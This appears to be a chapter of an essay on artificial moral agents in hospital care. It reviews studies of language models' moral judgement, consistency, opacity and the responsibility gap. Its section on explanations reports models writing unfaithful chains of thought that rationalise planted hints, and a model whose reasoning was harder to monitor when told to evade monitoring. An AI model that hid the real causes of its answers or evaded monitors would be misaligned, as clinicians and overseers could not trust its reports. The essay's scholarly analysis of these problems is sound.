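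An AMA that assigns beds has to do better than a plain program that applies the committee's policy and leaves unusual cases to a doctor, just as a home-care AMA has to do better than a device that calls the nurse. The plain program would also be quick and consistent, so the AMA could do better only in the unusual cases.

That difference may be very hard to detect. Suppose 20 out of every 1,000 bed decisions fall outside the policy, and someone dies in 30% of those cases if a doctor takes over but in 25% if the AMA decides. The AMA would then prevent one death per 1,000 decisions. By the usual formula for the size of a trial, researchers would need about 1,250 such cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, so they would have to follow about 125,000 bed decisions. Robbins grants that a triage robot might do less harm than people, but thinks that testing this is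 "next to impossible", especially before anyone uses the robot.

A hospital could more easily run both programs for a year without showing the doctors their output, while the doctors made decisions as usual. It could record how long the doctors took, and ask a second doctor to decide from the same notes to see how often the two disagreed. This would measure delay and inconsistency without putting any patient at risk. It would also show how often the AMA disagreed with the doctors, but not whether a patient who went without a bed would have survived with one.

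## Do machines judge ethical cases well enough?

If a machine and a doctor disagree about who should get a bed, the disagreement is a reason to use the machine only if the machine is the better judge. Some machine ethicists expect that it will be. James Gips wrote in 1994 that few people live "flawlessly as moral saints", but that a robot could. In 2001 the philosopher Eric Dietrich suggested that humans, whom he called "genetically hardwired to be immoral", should leave the planet to machines. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who quote both writers, think the underlying idea is that a machine would reason impartially, consistently and without emotion, and would never get tired.

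This can be attractive in medicine even to someone who doesn't share Dietrich's view of humanity. A consultant may decide the bed case less well at the end of a night shift than at noon. She may favour the patient who reminds her of her father, or the one whose family is standing in the corridor. If tiredness and favouritism cause many of the bad moral decisions in hospitals, a machine free of both should make fewer of them.

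### Better by what standard?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that a machine can be a better judge only if there are right answers to judge by. Error theorists hold that there are no moral truths, while moral sceptics allow that there may be some but deny that people can know them. Even philosophers who think people have moral knowledge disagree about how people get it, so an engineer has no agreed method to build into a machine. If a machine did discover a moral truth that everyone had missed, people would have to take it on faith.

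This objection proves too much, because if nobody can say that a machine judges better than a doctor, then nobody can say that it judges worse, or that an experienced doctor judges better than a first-year student. People can also recognise many moral mistakes without a complete theory of ethics, such as a doctor giving the bed to her cousin or forgetting to check for written instructions before withdrawing treatment. A machine that made fewer such mistakes would be better in an ordinary sense. If it could also give reasons for its moral discoveries, people would not have to take them on faith, since people do sometimes change their moral views after hearing a good argument.

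But the reply works best for mistakes that everyone recognises. In the bed case, two careful doctors can know all the facts, have no relatives among the patients, and still disagree, so it is much less clear what a better judge would do differently.

### Emotion and care

Several philosophers and psychologists think emotion is a necessary part of moral judgement. If they are right, an AMA would need emotions, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins thought was "not even on the horizon". In the refusal case, a nurse who feels uneasy about the old man's answer may ask another question and learn he is afraid of choking. Without that unease, she might just write "refused" in his notes.

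Her unease is useful because it leads her to ask about his fear, but a machine might discover the fear another way, such as by asking every patient who refuses a tablet whether something about it worries him. Language models make the objection harder to assess because they learn from text by people who have emotions. A model may mention the fear of choking because many nurses have written about it. Emotion can also distort judgement, as when the consultant favours the patient who reminds her of her father.

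In *Why care resists coding*, the philosopher Nils-Frederic Wagner raises a related objection. He says care has three elements: responding to a patient's needs as they change, treating the patient as a particular person rather than a case, and being answerable for how one has interpreted those needs. He imagines a patient who has just left hospital and gets automated messages asking about pain and fever. The system may catch danger signs, but it relies on scripted thresholds, whereas a clinician might notice what the patient leaves out.

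Wagner also cites an experiment by Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues, who randomly assigned patients to scenarios with a doctor, a doctor assisted by AI, or AI alone. Patients in the last group reported less trust and satisfaction, and were less willing to use such care again. That is a good reason not to force a machine on patients, but the experiment measured their feelings about the machine rather than how well it judges.

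Wagner's target is the machine that replaces a caregiver, and he accepts AI that supports clinicians who remain answerable. His objection has little force in the bed case, since neither patient needs a relationship with whoever allocates the beds. It has more in the refusal case, because deciding well includes finding out why the old man refuses. A machine that doesn't understand what it is like to be old and tired of tablets may not know what to ask. (A nurse of 25 has never been old either, but she has been ill and tired.)

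### How people rate a machine's advice

The results that most favour machines come from asking people to rate moral advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults ten pairs of answers to moral questions. University students had written one answer in each pair and GPT-4 the other, but the raters were not told which was which. They generally thought GPT-4's answers were better. A published response, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to the answers' style. That is plausible, since students answering a researcher's questions have little reason to polish their prose.

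A harder test is to compare GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column that answers readers' moral questions. Marginal Revolution's *GPT as ethical advisor* (2024) reproduces the summary of an experiment that did this. People recruited online, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy with experience of ethical decisions rated the advice from both. There was no significant difference in how useful they found it.

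Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with Appiah's in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, and Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral and trustworthy. The Decoder reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and that GPT-4o did better on almost every measure except nuance, where the difference was not significant. In an earlier study, 501 people compared GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations of moral judgements with those of ordinary people, and also preferred the model's by a small margin.

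These are impressive results for a machine that wasn't designed to give ethical advice. But Appiah writes for a large newspaper audience, which may want wit or an unexpected angle, and the raters didn't have to face the consequences of the advice. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with caution because the column's questions are so difficult. When even experts find a question difficult, an answer's appeal to members of the public doesn't show that it is correct.

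### How often models agree with doctors

Researchers can instead compare a machine's answers with clinicians' answers. Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues (2024) did this in a preprint, *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*. They had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B write 1,248 multiple-choice questions based on the ethics manual of the American College of Physicians. Each model answered all of them, and 12 physicians answered about 125 each.

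| Who answered | How often they agreed |
|---|---|
| Two models | 76.8% |
| Two physicians | 55.9% |
| A physician and a model | 57.9% |

A physician was therefore about as likely to agree with a model as with another physician. Soffer and colleagues suggest that models could be useful consultants in ambiguous cases because they agree with one another so consistently, but that doesn't follow from the table. The models learned from much of the same text, so they may agree because they share a mistake.

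One topic was a teenager who asks a doctor about sexual health. The models all chose strict confidentiality, while some of the physicians wanted exceptions when the patient or someone else was at risk. The models may have applied the principle more faithfully, or overlooked a good reason to depart from it. Soffer and colleagues also raise the possibility of *value pluralism*, the view that conflicting values can be equally correct. If that view is right, some of the physicians' disagreement was not a failure of judgement.

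How closely models agree with people also depends on how agreement is measured. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared GPT-4o and an older model, text-davinci-003, with 940 people who had rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with the people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations.

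Both can be true because correlation mostly measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Suppose people rate three acts 3, 4 and 5 for wrongness and a model rates them 1, 4 and 7. The correlation is perfect, but two of the model's three ratings are off by two points. If a home-care machine called the nurse whenever the model rated an act 6 or higher, it would call her about the act that people rated 5.

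### Full marks on a split panel

The ratings of Appiah and GPT-4o measured how good their advice seemed to readers, and the comparison with physicians' answers measured agreement with professionals. Neither measured whether the answers were right. Readers may like bad advice if it is clear and kind, and professionals can make the same mistake as one another. Doctors once commonly kept cancer diagnoses from patients, and a machine trained on their decisions would have agreed with them closely.

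Suppose ten clinicians discuss the withdrawal case, and six would continue treatment while four would stop. If the test counts the majority's answer as correct, a machine that answers "continue" gets full marks even though four of the clinicians disagree with it.

In a test of 100 such cases, all with the same 60–40 split, a machine that always sided with the majority would score 100%. The clinicians would average 60%. A newspaper could report that the machine had beaten the experts by 40 points, although it had only predicted what most of them would say. If the minority were right every time, the machine would be wrong in all 100 cases and still score 100%.

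The machine would also agree with the clinicians more often than they agree with one another. It would match a randomly chosen clinician 60% of the time, while two clinicians would agree only about 47% of the time (of the 45 possible pairs, 15 agree on continuing and 6 on stopping). A model could therefore produce a pattern like the one in the physicians' study just by giving the most common answer to each case.

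Using fewer experts makes the problem worse. The University of Miami's *Putting AI to the Test* describes a comparison of five models, including ChatGPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the opinions of one bioethicist, Kenneth Goodman. His colleagues might have answered differently, even if he is an excellent judge. METHAD's 75% agreement with the expected answers also depends on who supplied those answers. *Exploring the medical ethical limitations of GPT-4 in clinical decision-making scenarios*, a pilot survey, classes 7 of the model's 13 faulty responses as "ethical misalignment", but readers need to know what standard the assessors used before they can tell whether those responses were ethical mistakes.

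A better test would preserve the split between experts. It could check whether the machine recognises that they disagree and gives the best reasons on each side. A moral adviser that told the woman's doctors "most of your colleagues would continue, but here is why some would stop" might be very helpful. The test would be less useful for an AMA, which has to choose one option and act on it.

### Asking the same question twice

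Consistency is easier to test than correctness because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. A judge who answers no to both "Should the doctors continue treatment?" and "Should the doctors stop treatment?" has made a mistake.

Cheung and colleagues at University College London tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, and found that language models make this kind of mistake. In an example given by 404 Media, someone is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. The models tended to say no both when asked whether to leave the call and help, and when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping. PsyPost reports that the human participants did not show this bias, even when the researchers used more realistic dilemmas.

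The models also had a strong *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing that people share to a lesser degree. In a hospital, this bias would tend to favour whatever the staff are already doing. A biased adviser might recommend leaving the woman on her ventilator simply because she is on it, even if it would have recommended against starting.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as trivial as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models could not be upheld. A tired consultant may also be unreliable, but relabelling the options is unlikely to change her mind about a patient.

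The models are also not reliably impartial. In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan ran nine models through 50,400 trials of four dilemmas and found significant biases. The people in the dilemmas differed in protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race or sex that discrimination law covers. A model has no relatives to favour, but it can learn prejudices from the text people have written. These findings undermine the claim that machines are impartial by nature, though they don't show that machines are more prejudiced than doctors.

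### The newer models

Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*. They wrote 60 short cases about clinical practice, technology, research and public health, each ending in a question about a proposed action. Five models answered each question yes or no three times and rated their confidence from 0 to 1.

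| Model | Answered yes | Gave the same answer all three times | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.4% | 85% | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.4% | 100% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 95% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 90% | 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.7% | 100% | 0.80 |

Claude refused to answer one case, so its figures cover the other 59. It reported the lowest confidence but never changed an answer. Gemini reported the highest confidence and changed its answer in 6 of 60 cases. A doctor who sees a confidence of 0.95 therefore shouldn't assume the model would give the same answer if she asked again.

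Llama, a small model, was perfectly stable, but it was the outlier in 13 of the 19 cases where one model disagreed with the other four, nearly always because it answered no.

On average, two models gave the same answer 79% of the time, but they would have agreed about 53% of the time if they had answered at random with the same mix of yes and no. All five agreed in 32 of the 59 cases that every model answered. Without Llama, the other four agreed in 45. The researchers also compared the models' explanations in seven cases where all five had said no, and found materially different justifications in two.

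Mitsuyama and colleagues deliberately set no right answers, so their study can't show that any of the models judged well. Their scenarios had a median length of 18 words, too short for details such as what a woman on a ventilator once told her sister, or that her son stands to inherit her house. The team also had no trained clinical ethicist. They asked each question in only one form, so the study can't show whether these models still have the bias towards "no". All five models said no more often than yes, but that may have been because the proposed actions were bad ideas.

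None of these experiments covers a model released in 2026, and some used much older models. *A moral Turing test*, published in 2026, used two early GPT-3.5 models, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Newer models may lack some of the faults that researchers found in older models, but they may also have new ones. A hospital would have to test the version it planned to use and retest it after each update. It could ask every question in both directions, as Cheung and colleagues did, and change one fact at a time to see whether the answer changed when it should.

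The current evidence gives a hospital some reason to try a language model as a moral adviser. The model can be useful by raising a single consideration that the doctors had missed, and they can ignore the rest of its advice, provided they don't simply defer to it. The case for letting a model decide alone is much weaker. No experiment reviewed here shows that a machine is right more often than clinicians about difficult cases, and a model that changes its answer when someone rephrases the question lacks the consistency that was supposed to be one of the main advantages of machines.

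### One judge for every patient

Better engineering may stop machines from changing their answers when a case is rephrased. But as van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out, even perfect consistency benefits the public only if the answers are right.

Suppose ten doctors each see 100 patients a year who refuse a treatment, and one of the doctors bullies all 100 of hers into accepting. A program that replaced all ten doctors would mistreat 1,000 patients a year if it had the same fault and none if it didn't. If the chance of that fault is one in ten, the expected number of victims is still 100, but the hospital has exchanged a certain, limited harm for a small chance of a much larger one.

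The fault may also be harder to notice in the program. A nurse who works with all ten doctors can see that one behaves differently, and patients can ask for someone else. When every patient gets the same treatment, there is nothing to compare it with. However, a stubborn doctor may go on bullying patients until he retires, whereas once someone finds the fault in the program, the manufacturer may be able to correct it everywhere with one update.

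Consistency is also fair in one way. A patient who doesn't get the bed can reasonably complain if the consultant on duty the day before would have given it to him. A machine that treated like cases alike would remove that complaint, but if it consistently undervalued patients because of a disability, they would have a more serious one.

A hospital might try to catch consistent errors by using a second model to check the first. This would help with random mistakes, such as an answer that one model gives only once in three attempts. It would help much less with errors that both models had learned from the same sources, and a nurse would be a better check on those.

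## Does it matter that their decisions are opaque?

A nurse who thinks a program has treated a patient badly will probably ask why it made that decision, and sometimes nobody can tell her. A system is *opaque* when its users, and sometimes its developers, cannot tell why it gave a particular output. One can reasonably defend letting doctors use opaque systems to diagnose disease, but it is much harder to defend letting such a system decide which patients get a hospital bed.

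### Why a system may be opaque

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, borrow from another scholar, Burrell, a division of opacity by its source. A company or government may keep a system secret. Its users may lack the technical knowledge to understand it. Or the system may be so complicated that nobody can follow what it does, including the people who built it. These sources call for different remedies:

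| Source | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | A company won't say how its program forecasts a patient's stay | Disclosure, by court order if necessary |
| Lack of expertise | A family looks at METHAD's 54 connections and can't make sense of them | Training, or someone who can explain |
| Complexity | A language model has billions of parameters | Nothing yet solves this fully |

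If a developer publishes every parameter of a language model, the model is no longer secret, but it is still too complex to follow. Durán and Jongsma imagine stopping a complex algorithm partway through a run, when nobody could explain its current state or work out what came before or what would come next.

MedEthEx, the Andersons' program for cases where patients refuse treatment, avoids this problem because its whole rule fits in one sentence. A company could still keep the rule secret, and most patients would need help with the scores. But EthEl acts on the same rule, so not every AMA is complex. Machines that run on large neural networks are complex, but they can handle far more kinds of case.

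### Trusting a diagnosis that nobody can explain

Doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. They used aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and psychiatrists are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that this was false.

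Defenders of opaque diagnosis conclude that doctors should care more about whether a program works than about how it works. Suppose an opaque program misses 5% of cancers and an explainable one misses 8%. Among 1,000 patients with cancer, a hospital that insisted on explanations would miss 30 more cases.

Durán and Jongsma call their version of this defence *computational reliabilism*. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing a program's result if the program produces trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy, whose reliability can be checked without anyone having to follow the calculation. Its developers can compare its answers with known solutions and experimental data, and check that the answers don't depend on some quirk of the model. Hospitals can look at its past successes and failures, and experts can judge whether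 its results make sense.

However, evidence that a system is reliable has to come from the place where it will be used. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen.

They also criticise the usual technical remedy of adding another program to display the factors behind a diagnosis, perhaps as a coloured map of the image. The doctor must trust that the map represents the original program correctly, and the program that drew it may be just as opaque. This is a fair warning, but researchers can test such a map. If it indicates that the diagnosis depended on the colour of a mole, they can change that colour in the image and see whether the diagnosis changes.

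Explanations can also reveal dangers that are not apparent from an algorithm's accuracy. Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu (2022), in *Three observations about justifying AI*, describe an algorithm that rated patients with asthma as less likely than others to die of pneumonia. These patients were less likely to die because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that treated them less because of their low risk scores could have killed some of them, even though the algorithm was accurate on average. Anyone who saw that the algorithm treated asthma as a sign of lower risk would have been suspicious.

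*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compares an opaque program to a medical student who memorises that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student may do well in multiple-choice exams and still misdiagnose a patient whose confusion has another cause. Reliability in tests is therefore a good reason to trust an opaque program, but only for the task and the kinds of patient that the tests covered.

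### Why the defence doesn't carry over to moral decisions

Durán and Jongsma do not extend their defence to moral decisions. They say a reliable result is "necessary but not sufficient" to justify what a doctor does about it. Their example is an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups trust the algorithm and believe they are putting safety first.

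Suppose the algorithm gives each of 100 babies a 20% risk of infection. Doctors can check this figure against what happens to similar babies who don't get early antibiotics. If it is accurate, about 20 in every 100 will develop the infection. But follow-up can't show whether it is right to expose 80 babies to side effects without benefit to protect the other 20.

A machine that made this choice would need a record of good decisions as well as good forecasts, and somebody would have to judge which decisions were good. In practice, this means measuring how often the machine agrees with clinicians or ethicists, who may be wrong. Outcomes also provide some evidence. If the old man in the refusal case says the machine bullied him, that is evidence against it. Patients' reactions are less informative in the bed case, because the patient who got the bed will probably approve of the decision and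 the other may have died.

### Are patients owed reasons?

Muralidharan and colleagues think reliability would sometimes not be enough, even if a hospital could measure it. They imagine a doctor telling a patient that she can't have chemotherapy, that nobody knows exactly why, and that the algorithm is rarely wrong. Most people would find this unsatisfactory.

Their argument starts from a general duty to make decisions that the available reasons support. It is wrong to serve a guest a glass that you have good reason to think contains petrol, even if it turns out to be whisky. An algorithm's success rate describes patients in general, but the decision about chemotherapy concerns one woman. The treatment may have been able to make her life more comfortable but not longer, while the algorithm's decision was based only on length. In that case the decision left out something that mattered to her,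 and it would be unjust however often the algorithm was right about others. On this view, the doctor's silence matters because it suggests that no good enough reason exists.

Defenders of opaque systems can rightly cite a long record of success as a good reason to trust an algorithm's forecast of whether a drug will shrink a patient's tumour. But that record can't justify the algorithm's decision about whether a more comfortable life is worth the cost of the drug, because it can't show that the algorithm gave the patient's comfort the right weight.

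Muralidharan and colleagues think doctors needn't understand an algorithm's inner workings if an added program gives a medical justification for each recommendation. The doctor could reject a recommendation if its justification made no sense. Similar software already exists for identifying birds, and it justifies the label "western grebe" by listing the bird's long white neck, yellow beak and red eyes. A doctor with such a program might well have caught the mistake about asthma.

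It would help much less in the bed case. "She will gain the most years of life" and "he has the most to lose without the bed" are both respectable justifications, and the program could produce whichever one fitted the choice the algorithm had already made. So the doctor would see nothing wrong, even if the algorithm had favoured one patient because of his postcode.

Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, say that a moral explanation has to show why one consideration outweighs another. They describe a 17-year-old, HIV-positive since birth, who began refusing his antiretroviral drugs in hospital. He understood the consequences, and his nurses were distressed by his refusal and by the thought of forcing him. An ethicist told them that it can be right to force a single life-saving dose on a distressed patient. But this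 boy would have to be forced twice a day, indefinitely, and the drugs could help him in the long run only if he cooperated. With this reasoning, the nurses could explain the decision to his family.

A program might report that a patient's autonomy outweighed the benefit to his health. Byrnes and Robinson compare this to explaining that a football team won because it scored more points. They think this objection applies even to systems whose workings people can read. METHAD can display the weight it gives to autonomy, and a rule-based program can display its rule, but neither can show why that weight or rule is right.

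They are correct about the software. MedEthEx uses its thresholds because they fit its four training cases, which wouldn't justify a decision to a patient. But people can supply the missing reasons, provided they can read the rule. An ethics committee that read the rule and agreed with it could publish an argument in its favour, which nurses could then give to patients.

How much explanation a hospital owes depends on the stakes. In *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, Ibrahim and Hudson (2026) see little wrong with an opaque program that predicts who will miss an appointment, because its mistakes lead at worst to a wasted slot or an unnecessary text message. They would require much more explanation for a program that decides which emergency patients are seen first.

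### Taking moral advice on trust

Suppose the doctors in the withdrawal case consult an adviser with an excellent reputation, and it tells them to stop treatment without saying why. Philosophers call it *moral deference* if the doctors accept this advice on the adviser's authority without understanding the reasons for it. Many philosophers find moral deference troubling, although they don't object to taking a historian's word for a date.

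*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) contrasts deference with what it calls inspiration. A man can tell his friend that it is raining, or he can point at the window. She learns the same fact either way, but her belief depends on his being trustworthy only if she takes his word for it.

Landes and colleagues follow the philosopher Hills in distinguishing knowing *that* something is wrong from understanding *why*. Someone who understands why can work out what to do in a new case. The doctors who simply obeyed the adviser may not know what to do next week, when another patient has slightly better chances and her family disagrees about what she would have wanted. They would also have no grounds for their earlier decision if they learned that the adviser was faulty.

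But hospitals depend on doctors deferring to the moral judgment of others. Junior doctors follow the advice of ethics committees without always understanding the argument for it, and a doctor who knows she has grown too fond of a patient may do well to let colleagues decide. The patient benefits from a right decision whether or not the doctor understands it. So the argument from understanding shows that doctors who defer lack an understanding they ought to have, but not that their patients are worse off today.

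People's explanations of their own decisions are probably not much better. The consultant may give the bed to the patient who reminds her of her father, yet sincerely say that she based her choice on chances of survival. Durán and Jongsma cite the argument that holding machines to a higher standard is unfair, since people usually accept the explanations that others give after the event. Ibrahim and Hudson reply that human decisions can still be questioned and reflected on in a way that some algorithms' decisions cannot.

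Each side has a point. A colleague can question the consultant about her decision, and she may realise that she was biased. But she can't forget whom the patient looks like and decide again, whereas an engineer can rerun a program repeatedly with a single fact changed. This can show which facts affect the program's decisions even if nobody can interpret its parameters.

Byrnes and Robinson raise a dilemma about how much authority an opaque adviser should have. If clinicians may ignore its advice, they will follow it only when they already agree, so there is little point in asking. If they must follow the advice, nobody can stop the adviser when it is wrong.

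The dilemma is convincing for an adviser that gives verdicts without reasons. But an adviser that gives reasons can change a doctor's mind, and she can still reject reasons she thinks are bad. It may not matter whether the adviser believes or understands the reasons it gives. Landes and colleagues describe a biologist whose co-worker always jokes that she has messed up her statistics. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake.

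### Can a language model explain itself?

Language models seem to solve the problem of opacity because they give reasons when asked. Byrnes and Robinson were writing about programs that learn from cases marked right or wrong, but a good language model could probably point out, as their ethicist did, that forcing one dose on a patient is very different from forcing two doses a day for years.

That would be a justification for its recommendation, but perhaps not what caused it. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it correctly describes what led the model to its answer. Much of their work on faithfulness concerns the *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps that many models write before answering.

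Researchers can test whether a model's chain of thought is honest by adding a hint, such as "the answer is C", to a multiple-choice question. If the model switches its answer to C, an honest explanation would mention the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Otherwise, the models tended to write a plausible argument for the planted answer.

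Other researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it partly used something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When they asked how it had got the answer, the explanation it gave was the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

Such mismatches also occur when nobody has planted a hint. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a user gave a model a list of 14 television shows and asked it to choose two for a short story. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and the reason given in its chain of thought was the show's fame. The researchers list this as a case where the model left out the real cause of its choice.

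Medical explanations have similar problems. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers remove something that a model's explanation mentions and see whether the model's answer changes. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), Afolabi and colleagues used a test of this kind on medical reasoning and found that only about 10% of the steps individually affected the answer. Removing a step improved the model's predictions about as often as it harmed them. The other 90% of steps may still have contributed, because if two steps each support the same answer, removing either one may change nothing.

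A hospital cannot infer good reasoning from consistent answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* tested models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Models could answer consistently, or agree with each other, even when their explanations conflicted or merely rationalised the answer.

Barez and colleagues cite a warning that tests with hints can exaggerate how unfaithful a model's explanations are, since a model may use a hint without writing it down and still describe the rest of its reasoning correctly. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs the steps to get the answer, as it might in a long calculation. It may be less faithful on moral questions, because a model can often produce "stop treatment" without any such steps. In its review of earlier research, *Lie to Me* (2026) describes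 faithfulness as depending on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model which explains its diagnoses faithfully will do the same for its moral advice.

Developers might also train models to explain themselves better. *Position* (2026) suggests using tests of faithfulness as training targets. For instance, a model could be rewarded if its answer changes when someone changes the facts it claimed were decisive. This is promising, though a model might learn to pass its developers' tests and still give unfaithful explanations elsewhere. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that merely asking a model to explain itself is not enough.

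The reasoning of newer models will not necessarily be easier to monitor. OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It based this largely on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and it judged Astra to be better aligned overall.

Medical researchers don't always take account of these problems. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought, using GPT-4o to sort them. Of the 35 on medical AI, 14 treated the chain of thought as a true account of how the model reasoned.

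How much opacity matters depends on what the hospital uses the model for. Suppose a model advises doctors to take a woman off her ventilator because she once told her sister she would never want to live on one. The doctors can call the sister and decide for themselves how much the remark should count. If the remark is a good reason to stop, it remains one even if the model was actually influenced by the order in which the doctors listed the options.

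If the model controls the home-care machine, nobody checks its reasons before it acts. A supervisor may later read in the log that the machine left the old man alone out of respect for his wishes, and expect it to respect the next patient's wishes too. If it actually left him alone because he swore at it, a polite patient may get very different treatment. The hospital could check the logged reason by replaying the conversation without the swearing and seeing whether the machine still leaves him alone.

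### Who answers for the decision?

When a doctor's decision harms a patient, the patient can ask the doctor to explain it. Ibrahim and Hudson invent a case in which the doctors can't fully explain what happened. A 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department feeling unwell and slightly confused. A triage program rates her as unlikely to deteriorate from sepsis, so a senior doctor's review is delayed, and hours later she goes into septic shock. The program gives a lot of weight to a fast heartbeat, and her beta-blockers had kept her heart rate down. Her doctors never learn why the program discounted her confusion, because the company that sells it won't disclose how it works.

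Doctors are often unsure why a patient got worse, but they can usually keep investigating. Ibrahim and Hudson distinguish this ordinary uncertainty from *structural opacity*, where the design of a system prevents anyone from finding out. In their example, part of the obstacle is secrecy, which a court or a purchasing contract could remove, but the rest might remain even if the company handed over everything it had.

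Such cases may create a *responsibility gap*, where a machine has caused harm but no person can fairly bear full responsibility for it. People normally blame someone who could have known better and acted differently. But the doctor had no way to check the program's reasoning, its developers never met the patient, and the hospital may have bought a product that passed every required test. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* attributes the gap to clinicians delegating to algorithms they can't verify, which leaves it unclear whether the clinicians or the developers should answer for the result.

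Durán and Jongsma doubt there is a responsibility gap. Doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding them, and are still responsible for mistakes made with them. That is a good answer when a program supplies a forecast and a doctor decides what to do about it, but it is less helpful when the program makes the moral decision. A doctor can answer for choosing to use such a program, but if a family asks why it gave a hospital bed to another patient, she has no judgement of her own to defend.

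#### Assigning liability in advance

The law or a contract could name the person or company that must answer for a machine's mistakes. Ibrahim and Hudson note that professional guidance in the UK already leaves doctors responsible for decisions they make with the help of AI. This gives patients someone to complain to, but it can make a doctor answer for reasoning that she could not check. She may also lack the time or confidence to overrule the machine, a problem that studies of automation bias have examined.

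*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* proposes giving doctors real control to match their responsibility. It requires, among other things, that clinical judgement comes before the algorithm's output and that nobody forces clinicians to use automation. This makes the arrangement fairer, but a machine under that much control is no longer an artificial moral agent.

Manufacturer liability would be better suited to a machine that acts alone. It would compensate patients and give the company a reason to test its product. But a court may struggle to tell a defect from careless use if nobody can reconstruct what happened. A company that pays compensation may still be unable to explain the machine's decision to the patient.

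#### Sharing responsibility

Ibrahim and Hudson prefer to divide accountability among clinicians, hospitals and developers. The developer might answer for testing the program, the hospital for deciding where to use it, and the clinician for how she responded to its output.

The danger is that everyone involved in the sepsis case can truthfully claim to have done their part. The developer may have tested the program thoroughly, the hospital may have followed the instructions, and the doctor may have followed the hospital's protocol. People tolerate some medical harms that are nobody's fault, such as a rare reaction to a drug. It is harder to accept that a patient lost a bed because of a moral judgement that nobody made or is willing to defend. Dividing the tasks beforehand would help only if one party were assigned to approve the moral priorities the machine applies.

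#### A duty of candour

In the UK, a statutory *duty of candour* requires health-care providers to be open with patients after serious safety incidents, which includes telling them the known facts about what happened and apologising. Ibrahim and Hudson argue that opaque systems can prevent hospitals from fulfilling the purpose of this duty. They want an explanation to include the main clinical facts behind an output, the reasoning in medical terms, and how reliable the system is for similar patients.

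The duty does not require certainty, so a hospital could comply by admitting that it doesn't know why the program failed, but this wouldn't give the patient a reason. Some tools estimate which facts influenced an output, but Ibrahim and Hudson warn that these can be unstable and misrepresent the system. A hospital that presented such an estimate as the truth would mislead the patient, even if it was trying to be candid.

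Candour also comes too late to protect the patient, and a bad moral decision may never count as a safety incident. The family of the patient who didn't get the bed may still want an explanation, even if nothing went wrong by the hospital's own standards. If a program applied a committee's published policy, the hospital can tell them what the policy was and why the committee chose it. The hospital can also show them the reasons a language model gave for its choice, but would have to add that these may not be the real ones.

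## How could clinicians lose moral judgement?

Even a machine that makes good decisions and explains them accurately may weaken clinicians' moral judgement. Suppose that for five years the home-care machine, rather than a nurse, responds whenever a patient refuses a tablet. The nurse misses hundreds of conversations with patients who are frightened, stubborn or refusing for good reason. If the machine then breaks down, she may find it harder to tell these patients apart than she did before it arrived.

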